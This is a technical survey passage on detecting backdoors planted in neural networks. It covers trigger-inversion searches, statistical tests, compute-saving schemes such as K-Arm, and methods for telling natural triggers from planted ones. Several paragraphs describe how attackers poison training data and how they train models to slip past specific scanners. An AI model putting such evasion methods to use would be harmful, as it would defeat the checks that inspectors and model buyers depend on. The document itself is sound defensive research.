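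The search still works in such a model. In the traffic-sign experiment, it recovered the trigger for every target class, and all of these triggers were smaller than those recovered for the classes without a backdoor. An inspector who looks at the sorted sizes and the recovered images as well as the index can still notice that something is wrong.

### Using the success rate

If the search fixes the trigger's size or the amount of computation and measures the share of images that flip (the success rate), the inspector can apply a cut-off to that rate. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) does this for image classifiers built on CLIP, a model that links images and text. It runs the search for a single pass over the images and flags a class if the loss is unusually low and the success rate is high. In backdoored models trained on the Caltech101 image collection, the recovered trigger for the target class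 succeeded on 73% to 99% of images, depending on the type of attack, while no other class exceeded 29%. Without a backdoor, the highest rate for any class was 34%, so any cut-off between 34% and 73% would have separated the target classes from the rest.

*Pick your Poison* (2023) also scores models by a difference in success rates, on the grounds that practitioners will find it easier to interpret than a mask size and easier to set a threshold for. However, the threshold is valid only for the size limit and amount of computation used to test it.

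### Calibrating on clean models

An inspector with clean models for the same task could compute the same statistic for each of them and flag the suspect model only if its value is more extreme. But clean models are hard to get, and anyone who had a good one could use it instead of the suspect model.

*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) trains substitutes, called shadow models, on the inspector's small clean dataset. Its statistic requires no trigger search. The method takes one image from each class, adds random noise to it many times, and records how often the model predicts each class. It then averages these frequencies over the images and keeps the largest. In a clean four-class model, this largest average should be near a quarter, because the noisy copies of each image mostly stay in its class. A backdoor with a small, robust trigger places a region of the target class close to every image,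 so noise pushes more copies into that class, raising this average.

The method flags the suspect model if its value is higher than nearly all the shadow models' values. This bounds the false alarm rate, provided that shadow models tend to have higher values than properly trained clean models. Xiang and colleagues expect this because the shadow models are trained on less data.

The bound is itself a random quantity, since it depends on which shadow models the inspector happens to train. Its average follows from their theorem. With N shadow models, a significance level α, and the m highest values discarded as outliers, it is

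(m + l + 1) / (N + 1), where l is α(N − m + 1) rounded down.

For ten shadow models and α = 5%, the average bound is 1/11, or 9%. Discarding the two highest values makes the detector more sensitive but raises the bound to 3/11, or 27%. The guarantee is therefore weak unless the inspector trains many models. In the experiments, false alarm rates were between 0% and 10%.

Calibration also assumes that the suspect model was trained in much the same way as the clean models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives an example from language models, using a statistic computed from their weights. A threshold set on clean models gave no false alarms until it was tested on two more clean models, trained at a quarter of the learning rate, which scored 5% and 6% above it. An inspector who doesn't know how the suspect model was trained can't rule out a similar shift.

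### Correcting for the number of comparisons

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis developed several tests that need no clean models for comparison. The first, from 2019, replaces the anomaly index with a p-value, the probability that a clean model would produce a result at least as extreme. It assumes the trigger is a faint change added to the image and runs a separate search for each pair of source and target classes. With K classes, this gives K(K − 1) sizes, or 90 for a ten-class model.

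The test takes the reciprocal of each size, so that a small trigger becomes a large value r. It then fits a Gamma distribution, a standard curve for positive numbers with a long upper tail, to the values that are presumably honest. A backdoor with a single target class can affect at most K − 1 pairs, so the fit leaves out the K − 1 largest values. It also allows for the fact that some of those values may be honest, because otherwise the fitted tail would be too short. If G(r) is the fitted probability that an honest pair has a value no larger than r, then

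p = 1 − G(r_max)^(K(K − 1)),

where r_max is the largest value of all. An alarm follows if p is below 0.05.

The exponent accounts for the number of comparisons, which the anomaly index does not do. If only one pair in a thousand would have a value as large as r_max without a backdoor, finding one in a single comparison would be strong evidence. But with 90 pairs, p is 1 − 0.999⁹⁰, or 8.6%, which is too high to raise an alarm. *L-RED* (2020) applies the same correction to one size per class, with K as the exponent. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) computes a p-value for each possible target class, then corrects the smallest one for the K classes tested.

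Xiang and colleagues tried their 2019 test on 100 CIFAR-10 models. It detected 92% of the backdoors in two groups of 25 whose triggers worked on one source class, and all 25 in a group whose triggers worked on every class. It flagged none of the 25 clean models. When they fitted the distribution to all 90 values, including the suspicious ones, detection fell to between 44% and 52%. A backdoor makes several class pairs easy to flip, and their values stretch the fitted tail until the largest no longer looks unusual.

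The test also needs a correction for classes that the model already confuses. If the model already classifies some cars as trucks, a smaller change is enough to make it classify most cars as trucks. Xiang and colleagues estimate how much the existing confusion reduces the required change and add that amount to the measured size for that pair. This doesn't help with two classes that are close together but that the model rarely confuses. The test also still assumes that there is one target class and enough non-target classes to fit a distribution.

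### Judging each class on its own

*Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) does not compare classes. Its method computes the smallest change that flips the prediction for one image, then checks how many other images of the same class the change also flips. Because several changes can be close to the smallest, the method repeats the search from random starting points until no new images flip. The expected transferability is the share of other images flipped, averaged over all the images for which the search is run.

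In a clean model, the smallest change that flips the prediction for one image is an ordinary adversarial perturbation and seldom works on other images. In a backdoored model, the search finds the trigger from almost any image, and the trigger also works on the others. A class is therefore a suspected target if the changes that flip predictions to it have an expected transferability above ½.

The value ½ comes from a simple identity. Take two random images of the same class. Let A be the probability that each one's change also flips the other image, and B the probability that neither does. In the remaining cases, with probability 1 − A − B, only one of the two changes transfers, and by symmetry it is equally likely to be either. The expected transferability is therefore

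A + (1 − A − B)/2 = ½ + (A − B)/2.

It exceeds ½ exactly when mutual transfer is more common than no transfer. The claim that this happens for backdoors and not for clean models is empirical. Xiang and colleagues support it by showing that, for most pairs of images in clean models, flipping both predictions takes a larger change than flipping either one alone.

The threshold was tested on two-class models from six image datasets, with 20 clean images per class. For triggers added faintly to the image, the test found every target class in 136 of 145 backdoored models and flagged none of the 145 clean models. For patch triggers, it did so in 103 of 105 backdoored models but wrongly flagged 14 of the 145 clean ones.

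The test evaluates each class separately, so several backdoors can't mask one another. In nine models with up to 100 classes and one to three backdoors each, the highest transferability was between 0.65 and 0.99, compared with at most 0.27 in three clean models. The test needs more computation than Neural Cleanse because it repeats the search for every clean image, while Neural Cleanse runs one search per class.

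### Looking at the margin instead of the trigger

MM-BD, from the same research group, needs no clean images. For each class, it starts from random pixels and searches for the input that gives the largest margin between that class's score and the next-highest score. A backdoor's target class should have an unusually large maximum margin. Ordinary features such as the shape of a bird vary from image to image, but the trigger recurs almost unchanged in the training data, so the model overfits to it.

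Hang Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model. Suppose it classifies every training image correctly by a margin of at least τ. Before the attacker adds the trigger to an image, the source class scores at least τ higher than the target class, and afterwards it scores at least τ lower. The trigger must therefore shift the difference between the two scores by at least 2τ, twice the minimum margin for an ordinary image. This is only an intuition for deep networks, because they aren't linear.

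The test fits a distribution to all the margins except the widest, then computes a p-value for the widest, with K − 1 as the exponent. On the four datasets in the table above, it wrongly flagged 0% to 13% of clean models and detected 73% to 100% of backdoors, depending on the dataset and the type of trigger. It needs several classes to fit the distribution, so it doesn't solve the two-class problem. A badly unbalanced training set can cause the same overfitting without a backdoor. The method also doesn't recover a trigger for the inspector to examine, only a suspected class.

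Some honest classes stand out under almost any of these measures because their ordinary features are distinctive. Such a class can cause a false alarm, and it can also match the target class's score, so that the target no longer looks like an outlier. Yang and colleagues point out that an honest class has only its ordinary features, while the target class also has the trigger, so they suppress the ordinary features during the search. In a linear model, if the input must be perpendicular to all clean examples of a class, the maximum score is exactly zero for an honest class but still positive for the target class because of the trigger.

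For a deep network, the method first identifies which inner-layer values the model uses to recognise each class, then adds a penalty to the search whenever the altered image produces similar values. In the version for Neural Cleanse, the statistic is still the size of the mask, but the search now penalises overlays that flip the prediction by imitating the class.

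## Keeping the search affordable, and searching with little data or access

A full inspection repeats the search for every class, so its running time grows with the number of classes. On an Nvidia Titan X graphics card, Wang and colleagues needed 14.6 seconds per class for the YouTube Face model, or 5.2 hours for all 1,283 classes. For the face-recognition models with 2,622 classes, they estimated that a full scan would take up to 17 days, or about nine minutes per class. Each class takes longer because these networks are deeper and their images have 19 times as many pixels.

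If a trigger may work on only one source class, the inspector has to search every pair of source and target classes. This multiplies the running time by roughly N, the number of classes, so the YouTube Face scan would take about nine months at the same speed. Wang and colleagues suggest that a divide-and-conquer scheme could reduce the extra factor to log N, but they didn't test one.

The searches are independent, so running them in parallel on more graphics cards shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total work. Newer cards haven't solved the problem, because models have grown too. In *CLIP-Inspector*, Neural Cleanse took six hours for 50 classes, even on the much faster A100.

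### Dropping most classes early

Wang and colleagues noticed that the search finds a rough solution in its first few iterations and spends the rest refining it. They ran the search briefly on all 1,283 classes and, after each iteration, listed the 100 classes with the smallest triggers. After ten iterations, about 80 of the 100 classes stayed on the list from one iteration to the next. They stopped once more than 50 had stayed on the list for ten iterations in a row.

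They then completed the search for those 100 classes and for another 100 chosen at random. The random classes provide ordinary trigger sizes for the anomaly index. With only the 100 smallest triggers, the median would be far too low and the target class would no longer stand out.

The two stages took 35 and 44 minutes, for a total of 1.3 hours, 75% less than the 5.2 hours the full scan took. The shorter scan still found the target class, with an anomaly index of 3.92 compared with 3.91 for the full scan, and it wrongly flagged 9 clean classes instead of 23.

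Early selection can permanently discard a target class whose trigger is still large in the first stage. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* found that early selection was correct on only 58% of TrojAI models, averaged over four rounds.

A slightly longer first stage wouldn't fix this. In samples of 100 backdoored models per round, the target class had the smallest trigger in only 60% to 70% of models after brief optimisation. More optimisation raised the share to about 90%, but the amount needed differed between rounds.

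### Moving effort to the promising classes

K-Arm never permanently discards a class. Its name comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. In K-Arm, each "arm" is one search, either for a target class or for a pair of source and target classes. With N classes there are N + N(N − 1) = N² arms.

K-Arm first gives every arm two rounds of optimisation. A round ends when the search finds a smaller trigger that still flips at least 99% of the images, or when it has failed to do so in ten passes over them. After that, K-Arm chooses one arm at a time. In 30% of cases it picks at random, and otherwise it takes the arm with the highest score:

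score = (first trigger size − current trigger size) / time spent + 100,000 / current trigger size.

The first term is how fast the trigger has been shrinking, and the second is higher for smaller triggers. Suppose class A's trigger has gone from 2,000 to 1,900 in 20 units of time, while class B's has gone from 3,000 to 2,000. A scores 5 + 53 = 58 and B scores 50 + 50 = 100, so B gets the next round even though its trigger is larger. Early selection would have chosen A. If B's trigger later reaches 250, the second term alone is 400, and K-Arm keeps working on B even if progress slows.

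This saves time but leaves most searches unfinished, so comparing their trigger sizes with an anomaly index would make little sense. K-Arm instead flags a model if its smallest trigger is below a fixed size, 300 for TrojAI models and 350 for ImageNet models. Images of a different size or a different kind of task would require a new threshold.

With many classes, even two rounds per arm take a lot of compute, so K-Arm can first screen the arms without any search. When an attacker poisons the training data with a stamped picture of a dog labeled "cat", the picture still contains a dog, so the model also learns a weak link between dogs and the label "cat". The target class therefore tends to get a fairly high score on clean images of other classes. The screening keeps a class only if its score is in the top quarter on at least 65% of the clean images. For a source-target pair, the threshold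 is 90% of the source class's images. Screening runs the model once per image, and on ImageNet it cut the candidates from 1,000 classes to 20.

When two classes are similar, a small input change may flip the prediction from one to the other even without a backdoor. Such a change usually exists in both directions, whereas a backdoor makes the flip easy in only one. K-Arm therefore searches in both directions and favours pairs where the two directions need changes of very different sizes.

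The table gives averages over TrojAI rounds 2 to 4 for backdoors with polygon-shaped patch triggers. Many of these backdoors work on only one source class.

| Method | Correct verdicts | Seconds per model |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, all searches | 57% | 32,000 |
| Early selection | 55% | 3,500 |
| K-Arm | 79% | 1,773 |
| K-Arm with screening | 78% | 138 |
| K-Arm with screening, both directions | 89% | 278 |

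K-Arm is more accurate than an exhaustive search. According to the paper, this is because an exhaustive search also spends a long time on classes that have no backdoor, where it eventually finds small natural triggers that cause false alarms.

The time saved grows with the number of classes. In TrojAI's first round, whose models have five classes, K-Arm took 276 seconds per model, compared with 624 for Neural Cleanse. On 14 ImageNet models, half of them with a backdoor that works on all classes, Neural Cleanse took about 61 hours per model and classified 71% of the models correctly. K-Arm with screening took under four minutes per model and classified all 14 correctly.

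An attacker who knows about the screening can train the model to give the target class low scores on clean images. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* tried this on ten CIFAR-10 models. A strong version reduced detection from 100% to 40% but also cut clean accuracy from 80% to 65.5%, which a buyer would probably notice. A weaker version reduced detection to 70% and clean accuracy to 71.4%.

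### Object detectors

An object detector makes many predictions per image, because it draws a box around each object and labels it. A backdoor can change a label, move a box, or make the detector miss an object or detect one that isn't there. The inspector doesn't know which objects the trigger affects or where the trigger has to be. SSD, a common detector, computes 8,732 candidate boxes for every image and then discards all but a few, because most have low confidence or duplicate a better box.

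*ODSCAN* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024) makes the search manageable. Before searching, it selects likely pairs of affected object and target class from differences in behaviour that poisoned training data leave behind, much as K-Arm's screening does. It also searches only near existing objects, because a trigger rarely has a consistent effect on an object far away.

The third simplification is to treat a box moved by a backdoor as two ordinary misclassifications. The 8,732 candidates already cover almost every place where a box could go, so when a box seems to move, the model has reclassified the original candidate as background and a neighbouring candidate as the object. The search has to follow only a few candidates near the object. After the search finds a trigger, a final step checks that the trigger causes the suspected behaviour and that the model is confident in the result.

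ODSCAN needs the model's weights and usually about 20 clean images per class. In TrojAI's round 13, it took 431 seconds per model and reached an AUC of 0.926, compared with 0.763 for the next-best entry. In the programme's other round on object detectors, it came second with an AUC of 0.951. Cheng and colleagues point out that this round used only two model designs and one dataset, which favours detectors that learn from example models. They also adapted six image-classification scanners to the task. These judged 61% of models correctly on average, compared with 94% for ODSCAN.

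### With a single clean image

With only one image, Neural Cleanse can settle on an ordinary adversarial change that works on no other picture. Sun and Kolter (2023), in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, replace the missing images with random noise. Their method, SmoothInv, makes up to 40 noisy copies of the image, runs the model on each, and averages the class probabilities. If F is the suspect model, the smoothed model is

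G(x) = average of F(x + noise) over the noisy copies.

The search then looks for a change p that minimises

−log G_t(x + p), subject to ‖p‖₂ ≤ ε,

where G_t is the smoothed probability of class t and ‖p‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. There is no mask and no size penalty, only the limit ε.

This works because noise disrupts delicate adversarial changes more than it disrupts a backdoor. In one of their models, moderate noise cut accuracy on clean images from 69% to 3%, but the planted trigger still worked on 95% of images. Despite the smoothed model's low accuracy, its gradients still led to the trigger. Sun and Kolter also tried removing the noise with a generative image model before classification, but the triggers they found this way were usually less effective.

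They tested the method on four backdoored classifiers with patch triggers. For each classifier, they recovered a change from one image, measured its attack success rate on other images, and averaged that rate over ten starting images. The column "without smoothing" shows the results of the same gradient search on the original model.

| Planted trigger | Its own success rate | Neural Cleanse | Without smoothing | SmoothInv |
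|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygon on a traffic sign | 100% | 12% | 36% | 88% |
| Coloured 30-by-30 square | 54% | 16% | 54% | 88% |
| Nine pixels | 99% | 0% | 84% | 99.5% |
| One pixel | 80% | 0% | 85% | 99.5% |

Smoothing matters most for the two larger triggers. For the tiny ones, a plain gradient search from one image works well, so dropping the mask and its penalty must account for much of the improvement over Neural Cleanse.

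Some steps of the method require more than one image. Sun and Kolter tried eight combinations of noise level and ε and reported the one with the highest success rate, and they needed further images to measure that rate. Identifying the target class also requires other images, to test whether the recovered change transfers to them. The comparison in the table assumes that the target class is known. In these four models, changes computed for classes other than the target barely transferred, but Sun and Kolter didn't test clean models and left detection to future work.

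The method can also be slow. With the generative denoiser and ten noisy copies, one search takes five to six minutes, so searching 1,000 classes would take about four days. It is much faster without the denoiser.

### With unrelated, unlabelled images

A backdoor that works on any input should also work on pictures that belong to none of the model's classes. *CLIP-Inspector* therefore searches using 1,000 unlabelled photographs from a public collection, chosen to avoid overlap with the classes under inspection. This lets an auditor check a model without receiving any of the customer's data.

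The suspect models are versions of CLIP adapted by prompt tuning, which leaves CLIP itself unchanged and trains only a small additional network. This network adjusts the text description of each class to the image, and it contains the backdoor. For each class, the search looks for one change, limited to 4 out of 255 per colour value, that maximises the gap between the score of that class and the highest other score when added to all the photographs. This takes only 32 steps.

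The test covered ten image datasets, with one clean model and four backdoored ones for each. The method classified 47 of the 50 models correctly. Flagging every model would have been correct for the 40 with backdoors, so the AUC of 0.973 is more informative. Neural Cleanse had an AUC of 0.495, no better than guessing, and the mask-free search by Tao and colleagues had an AUC of 0.687. Most of the attacks used spread-out triggers, which neither search was designed to find. The method's three errors were on aircraft types, textures and satellite images, where the model had trouble distinguishing unfamiliar classes.

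Searching with unrelated images instead of images from the task made the recovered trigger only slightly less effective on average. For one of the attacks, the trigger worked on 95.3% of images, down from 98.6%. On a dataset of human actions, however, its success rate fell from 99% to 84%.

Using fewer photographs reduced success more. The average success rate was 89% with 500 photographs and 60% with 100, with rates on individual datasets ranging from 1% to 100% in the latter case. The search goes through the photographs only once, so with 100 it takes about four steps instead of 32, and some of this loss may come from the shorter search.

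The experiments searched at most 50 candidate classes per model, even for ImageNet, and always included the true target. A scan of 50 classes took less than an hour. At the same speed, scanning all 1,000 ImageNet classes could take most of a day.

### When there are no classes

An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar images get similar lists. Companies publish large encoders, and other people train small classifiers on top of them. An attacker can train an encoder to give every image with the trigger nearly the same embedding as one chosen target, such as a picture of a truck. A classifier built on this encoder tends to classify any image with the trigger as a truck.

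An inspector could build such a classifier and scan it, but this works only if the attacker's target is among its classes. In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) planted a backdoor whose target was a picture of the digit one. Neural Cleanse flagged a house-number classifier built on the encoder, with an anomaly index of 2.18. It did not flag classifiers for everyday objects and traffic signs, which scored 1.23 and 1.49.

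Their own method, DECREE, searches the encoder directly. Without a class to aim for, it looks for the smallest overlay that makes all images look alike to the encoder:

minimise the trigger size, subject to average similarity > 0.99.

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, so it is 1 when they point in the same direction. In one backdoored encoder, the average similarity between random images was 0.24 without the trigger and 0.99 with it. In a clean encoder, the same trigger raised it only from 0.22 to 0.29.

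DECREE's search returns a single trigger, so there are no other classes to compare it with. Instead, it divides the trigger size by the largest size possible for that image format and flags the encoder if the result is below 0.1. This rule flagged 330 of 333 backdoored encoders and 2 of 111 clean ones, and the AUC was 0.998. With only one search per encoder, DECREE scanned each of the smaller encoders in 15 to 20 seconds, while Neural Cleanse took 5 to 10 minutes after an hour spent training a classifier.

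The inspector doesn't need the encoder's own training data. Feng and colleagues got a similar separation with images from another dataset, and in one test the result hardly changed when they used 50 images instead of 1,000.

These figures are for patch triggers that nearly always work. DECREE missed two other attacks. One used a spread-out trigger, and the trigger DECREE recovered covered about 23% of the maximum. The other succeeded less than 10% of the time. An attacker can also train the encoder to keep the embeddings of triggered images apart. This got past the threshold but lowered the attack success rate from 99.7% to 69.9%.

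### With query access only

Every search described so far computes gradients, which requires the model's weights. A customer who uses a model through an online service can only submit images and read the output. In principle, the customer could estimate a gradient by changing one value at a time and observing how the output changes. For a 32-by-32 colour image, the mask has 1,024 values and the pattern 3,072, so a single estimate takes 4,097 queries per image. With a batch of 32 images, one step takes about 131,000 queries, and a search takes many steps.

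A query-only inspection therefore has to search far fewer values or avoid the search altogether. An inspector could assume the trigger is a plain square and vary only its position, size and colour, but would then miss any other kind of trigger. The noise test in *CBD* is another option, since it uses only the model's predicted classes.

K-Arm's screening also works without gradients if the service returns a score for every class. In a small test, the screening alone correctly separated eight backdoored models with input-dependent triggers from eight clean ones. Neither test recovers a trigger, so an alarm gives an inspector a suspected class but no input change to examine.

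### Choosing a method

| What the inspector has | Suitable method | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, clean images, up to a few dozen classes | Full search for every class | Slow if the trigger may work on only one source class |
| Weights, clean images, hundreds of classes or many pairs | K-Arm with screening | Fixed size threshold; an attacker can weaken the screening |
| Weights of an object detector, about 20 images per class | ODSCAN | Built for known types of attack with patch triggers |
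| Weights and one clean image | SmoothInv | Needs more images to confirm the target class |
| Weights of a prompt-tuned CLIP model, no images from its task | CLIP-Inspector | Needs about 1,000 unrelated images; weaker when classes are hard to tell apart |
| Weights of an encoder, no classes | DECREE | Misses spread-out and unreliable triggers |
| Predictions only, some clean images | Noise test from CBD | Recovers no trigger; needs shadow models |

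## Checking what the search found

An unusually small trigger for one class may be the attacker's own trigger, a smaller pattern that activates the same backdoor, or a natural trigger in a model that nobody tampered with. The inspector's next step depends on which it is. Someone who wants to block inputs that carry the attacker's trigger needs a close match to it, while someone deciding whether to trust a supplier mainly needs to know whether there was an attack.

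### Planted and recovered triggers

An inspector never sees the planted trigger, but Wang and colleagues knew the trigger in each of their six backdoored models, so they could compare it with the one they recovered. For each model, the table gives the size of both triggers, followed by the average response of a small group of neurons near the end of the network.

| Model | Planted size | Recovered size | Response, clean images | Response, recovered trigger | Response, planted trigger |
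|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 16 | 12.0 | 1.19 | 4.20 | 4.74 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 | 42.9 | 270 | 304 |
| YouTube Face | 25 | 22.8 | 137 | 1,004 | 1,172 |
| PubFig | 576 | 171 | 5.38 | 19.3 | 25.9 |
| Trojan Square | 3,481 | 311 | 2.14 | 8.10 | 17.1 |
| Trojan Watermark | 3,598 | 574 | 1.20 | 6.93 | 14.0 |

In the first four models, which Wang and colleagues backdoored with the BadNets method, the recovered trigger was in the same corner as the planted white square. But some pixels were missing in the digit and PubFig models, and many of the recovered pixels in the colour images weren't white. In the other two models, Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, the recovered trigger was in a different part of the image and looked nothing like the planted one. All six recovered triggers still worked on more than 97.5% of images, slightly better than the planted ones.

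The sizes differ partly because the search drops nearly redundant pixels, like the fourth corner pixel in the toy example. The model may also have learned the trigger's shape and colour only roughly, in which case the pattern that activates the backdoor most efficiently differs slightly from the one the attacker stamped on the images.

Wang and colleagues attribute the much larger gap in the two Trojan models to how the attack works. The attacker picks neurons inside a trained model, computes a trigger that strongly excites them instead of using an arbitrary sticker, and then retrains the model to connect those neurons to the target class. Many other patterns can excite the same neurons, and the search returns the smallest one it can find.

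This shrinkage helps detection, because a recovered trigger of size 311 stands out more than one of size 3,481. But it also makes the recovered image a poor guide to the trigger the attacker will use. The pattern recovered from Trojan Square, for example, is in a different part of the picture from the attacker's trigger.

The match also depends on the kind of trigger. When Cheng and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on TrojAI models, it almost exactly recovered a polygon that works on every class. For photo filters, slight image warping, and polygons that work on only one source class, the recovered triggers were mostly quite unlike the planted ones.

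### Comparing inner activations

Two patterns that look different may still have the same effect inside the network. To test this, Wang and colleagues examined the second-to-last layer, whose values feed directly into the class scores. They ranked its neurons by how much more strongly each responded to images with the trigger than to clean ones. The attack still worked when they set all but the top 1% of these neurons to zero. The last three columns of the table give the average response of this top 1% over 1,000 images.

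In the BadNets models, the recovered trigger increased the response of the backdoor's neurons by 68% to 87% of the planted trigger's increase. The lowest figure was for PubFig, but it is still a good match for a trigger less than a third of the original size. In the Trojan models, the recovered trigger produced only 40% and 45% of the planted trigger's increase. Both triggers make the model predict the target class, but the planted one activates the backdoor's neurons much more strongly. This difference matters when the inspector uses the recovered trigger to repair the model.

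The comparison is less conclusive than it looks, because any image that the model assigns to a class must produce values in this layer that favour that class, with or without a backdoor. Some overlap between the two triggers is inevitable. Wang and colleagues compared triggered images with randomly chosen clean ones, but a stricter test would have used clean images of the target class. Ex-Ray, a later method for recognising natural triggers, uses roughly this idea.

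### Why clean models have triggers

Natural triggers arise most easily between classes that look alike. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen et al., 2021) gives an example from TrojAI's second round, in which a clean model had to distinguish two blue octagonal traffic signs that differed only in the small symbol in the middle. The search recovered a small patch that resembled the target class's symbol. This result is correct, because pasting on the other sign's symbol is the smallest change that turns one sign into the other.

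Part of an object is sometimes enough to flip the prediction. Liu and colleagues found a 25-by-25 patch that made a clean ImageNet model classify 78% of hummingbirds as juncos, another kind of bird. The enlarged patch shows something like a junco's eye and beak.

Some natural triggers do not depend on similar classes. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) found a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the image, that made an ordinary ImageNet model assign 94% of the 50,000 validation images to one class. The trigger that other researchers had planted in an ImageNet model covered 4.6% of the image. The natural trigger was smaller than the planted one, whereas *Neural Cleanse* assumes that planted triggers are smaller.

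Tao and colleagues looked for natural triggers in 56 models downloaded from public collections, 40 of them image classifiers. They imitated known attacks one by one, and counted a natural trigger only if it was no larger than the planted trigger in the corresponding attack. They found 315 in total, with at least one in every model. On the same models, Neural Cleanse found 24 and the mask-free search found 65, all of them patches.

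The total includes some easy cases. One of the imitated attacks replaces half of the picture with half of a picture from another class, which fooled the 20 CIFAR-10 models 99.95% of the time. Tao and colleagues don't find this surprising. The result for small patches is more informative: they had an average success rate of 88%, and none fell below 75%. The warping attack had almost no natural counterpart. The best natural warps worked on only 32% of images on average, presumably because ordinary photographs don't contain such distortions and the models had never learned to associate them with a class.

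If natural triggers come from the training data, models trained on the same data should share them. Tao and colleagues checked this by computing triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 models and trying them on five others with different designs. Most triggers flipped the prediction on more than 70% of images, and the weaker ones flipped about half. The model's design and training procedure mattered less than the data. The researchers suspect that the models learn the same superficial features from the data, such as a texture common in one class.

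This suggests a simple check, although Tao and colleagues don't propose it. An inspector who has another model for the same task from a trusted source can try the recovered trigger on it. A natural trigger will often work there too, but there is no reason to expect a planted white square to. The inspector learns less if the trigger fails, since some natural triggers don't transfer well either.

### Natural triggers in the TrojAI models

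Reese and colleagues devote a chapter of TrojAI's final report to what they call natural vulnerabilities. They avoid the term "natural Trojans" in most of the chapter because "Trojan" implies intent.

They began with the models that detectors got wrong. For each of the first 12 rounds, they took every team's best detector, left out the weak ones, and listed the clean models that at least half of the remaining detectors had misjudged. In most rounds, these made up between 4% and 14% of the clean models. Round 2 had only two out of 72, although Liu and colleagues reported that up to 40% of that round's clean training models had deceptive natural triggers. A count based on the best detectors will be lower, because those detectors are the ones that can handle natural triggers.

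To see whether the misjudged models had anything in common, Reese and colleagues compared their training settings with those of 10,000 random groups of clean models. In round 4, an image round, the misjudged models stood out in only one setting. They had received stronger adversarial training, or training on deliberately altered images. This is odd, because the organisers had introduced adversarial training in round 3 to suppress natural triggers. However, round 4 had only six misjudged models, and many clean models with the same setting were judged correctly. Reese and colleagues draw no causal conclusion.

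Reese and colleagues then searched for natural triggers directly, using the traffic-sign models of round 11. Each image was 256 by 256 pixels and showed a sign in front of a street scene. They looked for a patch that made the model consistently misclassify images of one class as the same other class. They placed the patch either in the top right corner of the background, with a side of 16, 32 or 48 pixels, or on the sign itself, where it covered between 5% and 75% of the sign. The smallest patches on the sign, covering 5% to 15%, imitated the polygons that the organisers had planted in the backdoored models. They repeated each search with five random starting points.

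Large patches in the background worked on nearly every model, clean or backdoored, because the model treated the patch as the main sign. Small background patches typically worked on fewer than 20% of images. Plain black squares and random noise had no effect in the background at any size, and on the sign they worked less well than the optimised patches.

In the backdoored models, some of the small patches on the sign were unusually successful, and in many of these cases the search had rediscovered the backdoor. For source classes that a planted trigger acted on, 73% of the patches led to that trigger's target class, and most of these also looked similar to the planted polygon. When Reese and colleagues set aside all patches that shared a source or target class with a planted trigger, success rates were about the same in clean and backdoored models. None of the remaining small patches on a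 sign had a success rate above 80%, while the planted triggers worked almost every time.

They conclude that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack and that natural ones didn't distort the programme's results. This is convincing for round 11, but natural triggers were hardly a problem there. Only one of that round's 108 clean models was wrongly flagged by half the detectors, and the models had received adversarial training of varying strength. Natural triggers may be a bigger problem in ordinary models. The patches that Tao and colleagues found in downloaded CIFAR-10 models worked on 88% of images on average, so an inspector can't treat a success rate above 80% as proof of an attack.

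### Ex-Ray: does the trigger only supply the target's features?

A natural trigger usually adds a feature of the target class to the image, such as a beak or the symbol on a sign. A planted trigger can be unrelated to the target class, such as a purple polygon. Ex-Ray, a method by Liu and colleagues, tests for this difference by taking a trigger found by any search and comparing the features it changes with the features that distinguish the original class from the target class.

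The features are the values in one of the network's late layers. Let g(x) be these values for an image x, and let h be the rest of the network, which turns them into a prediction. For an image a of the source class and an image b of the target class, Ex-Ray looks for a mask M with one number between 0 and 1 per feature, such that

h( (1 − M) · g(a) + M · g(b) ) = target class,

h( (1 − M) · g(b) + M · g(a) ) = source class.

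This is the same blending formula as in the trigger search, applied to inner values instead of pixels. Swapping the masked features between the two images must swap their predictions. A mask that selects every feature always does this, so the method minimises the sum of M to keep only the features needed for the swap. It fits one mask to many pairs of images at once.

The method computes two masks like this. One compares clean images of the source class with clean images of the target class. The other compares clean source images with the same images after the trigger has gone on. It then measures how much they overlap:

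overlap = Σ min(M₁, M₂) / min(Σ M₁, Σ M₂).

Ex-Ray classifies the trigger as natural if the overlap exceeds a chosen threshold. Suppose the layer has five features and the mask for the two classes is (0, 0, 1, 0, 1). A trigger with the mask (0, 0, 1, 0.5, 0.5) has an overlap of 1.5/2, or 75%, so it mostly supplies features the target class already has. A trigger with the mask (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) has no overlap, so it must work through other features.

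Several small masks may swap the predictions, so the overlap can be low by chance. Ex-Ray therefore also tests each mask in the other's place. If both still swap the predictions for more than 80% of the images, it classifies the trigger as natural despite the low overlap.

The swap has to work in both directions because a trigger can change a prediction by hiding features of the source class as well as by adding features of the target class. In one clean model, Liu and colleagues first computed masks that only had to turn source images into the target class. The mask for the two classes and the mask for a natural trigger shared only one feature, although the trigger looked just like the target's symbol. When the swap had to work in both directions, the two masks overlapped heavily.

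Liu and colleagues tested Ex-Ray mainly with triggers from ABS. They let ABS search for large triggers so that it would miss few backdoors and raise many false alarms for Ex-Ray to remove. The table covers patch triggers. Its last column gives the accuracy of a detector that calls every model clean.

| Search and models | Backdoors found, before → after | False alarms, before → after | Correct verdicts, before → after | Calling all clean |
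|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS, TrojAI round 2 | 254 → 198 of 276 | 218 → 19 of 552 | 71% → 88% | 67% |
| ABS, TrojAI round 3 | 235 → 200 of 252 | 208 → 46 of 504 | 70% → 87% | 67% |
| ABS, TrojAI round 4 | 137 → 105 of 143 | 355 → 53 of 504 | 44% → 86% | 78% |
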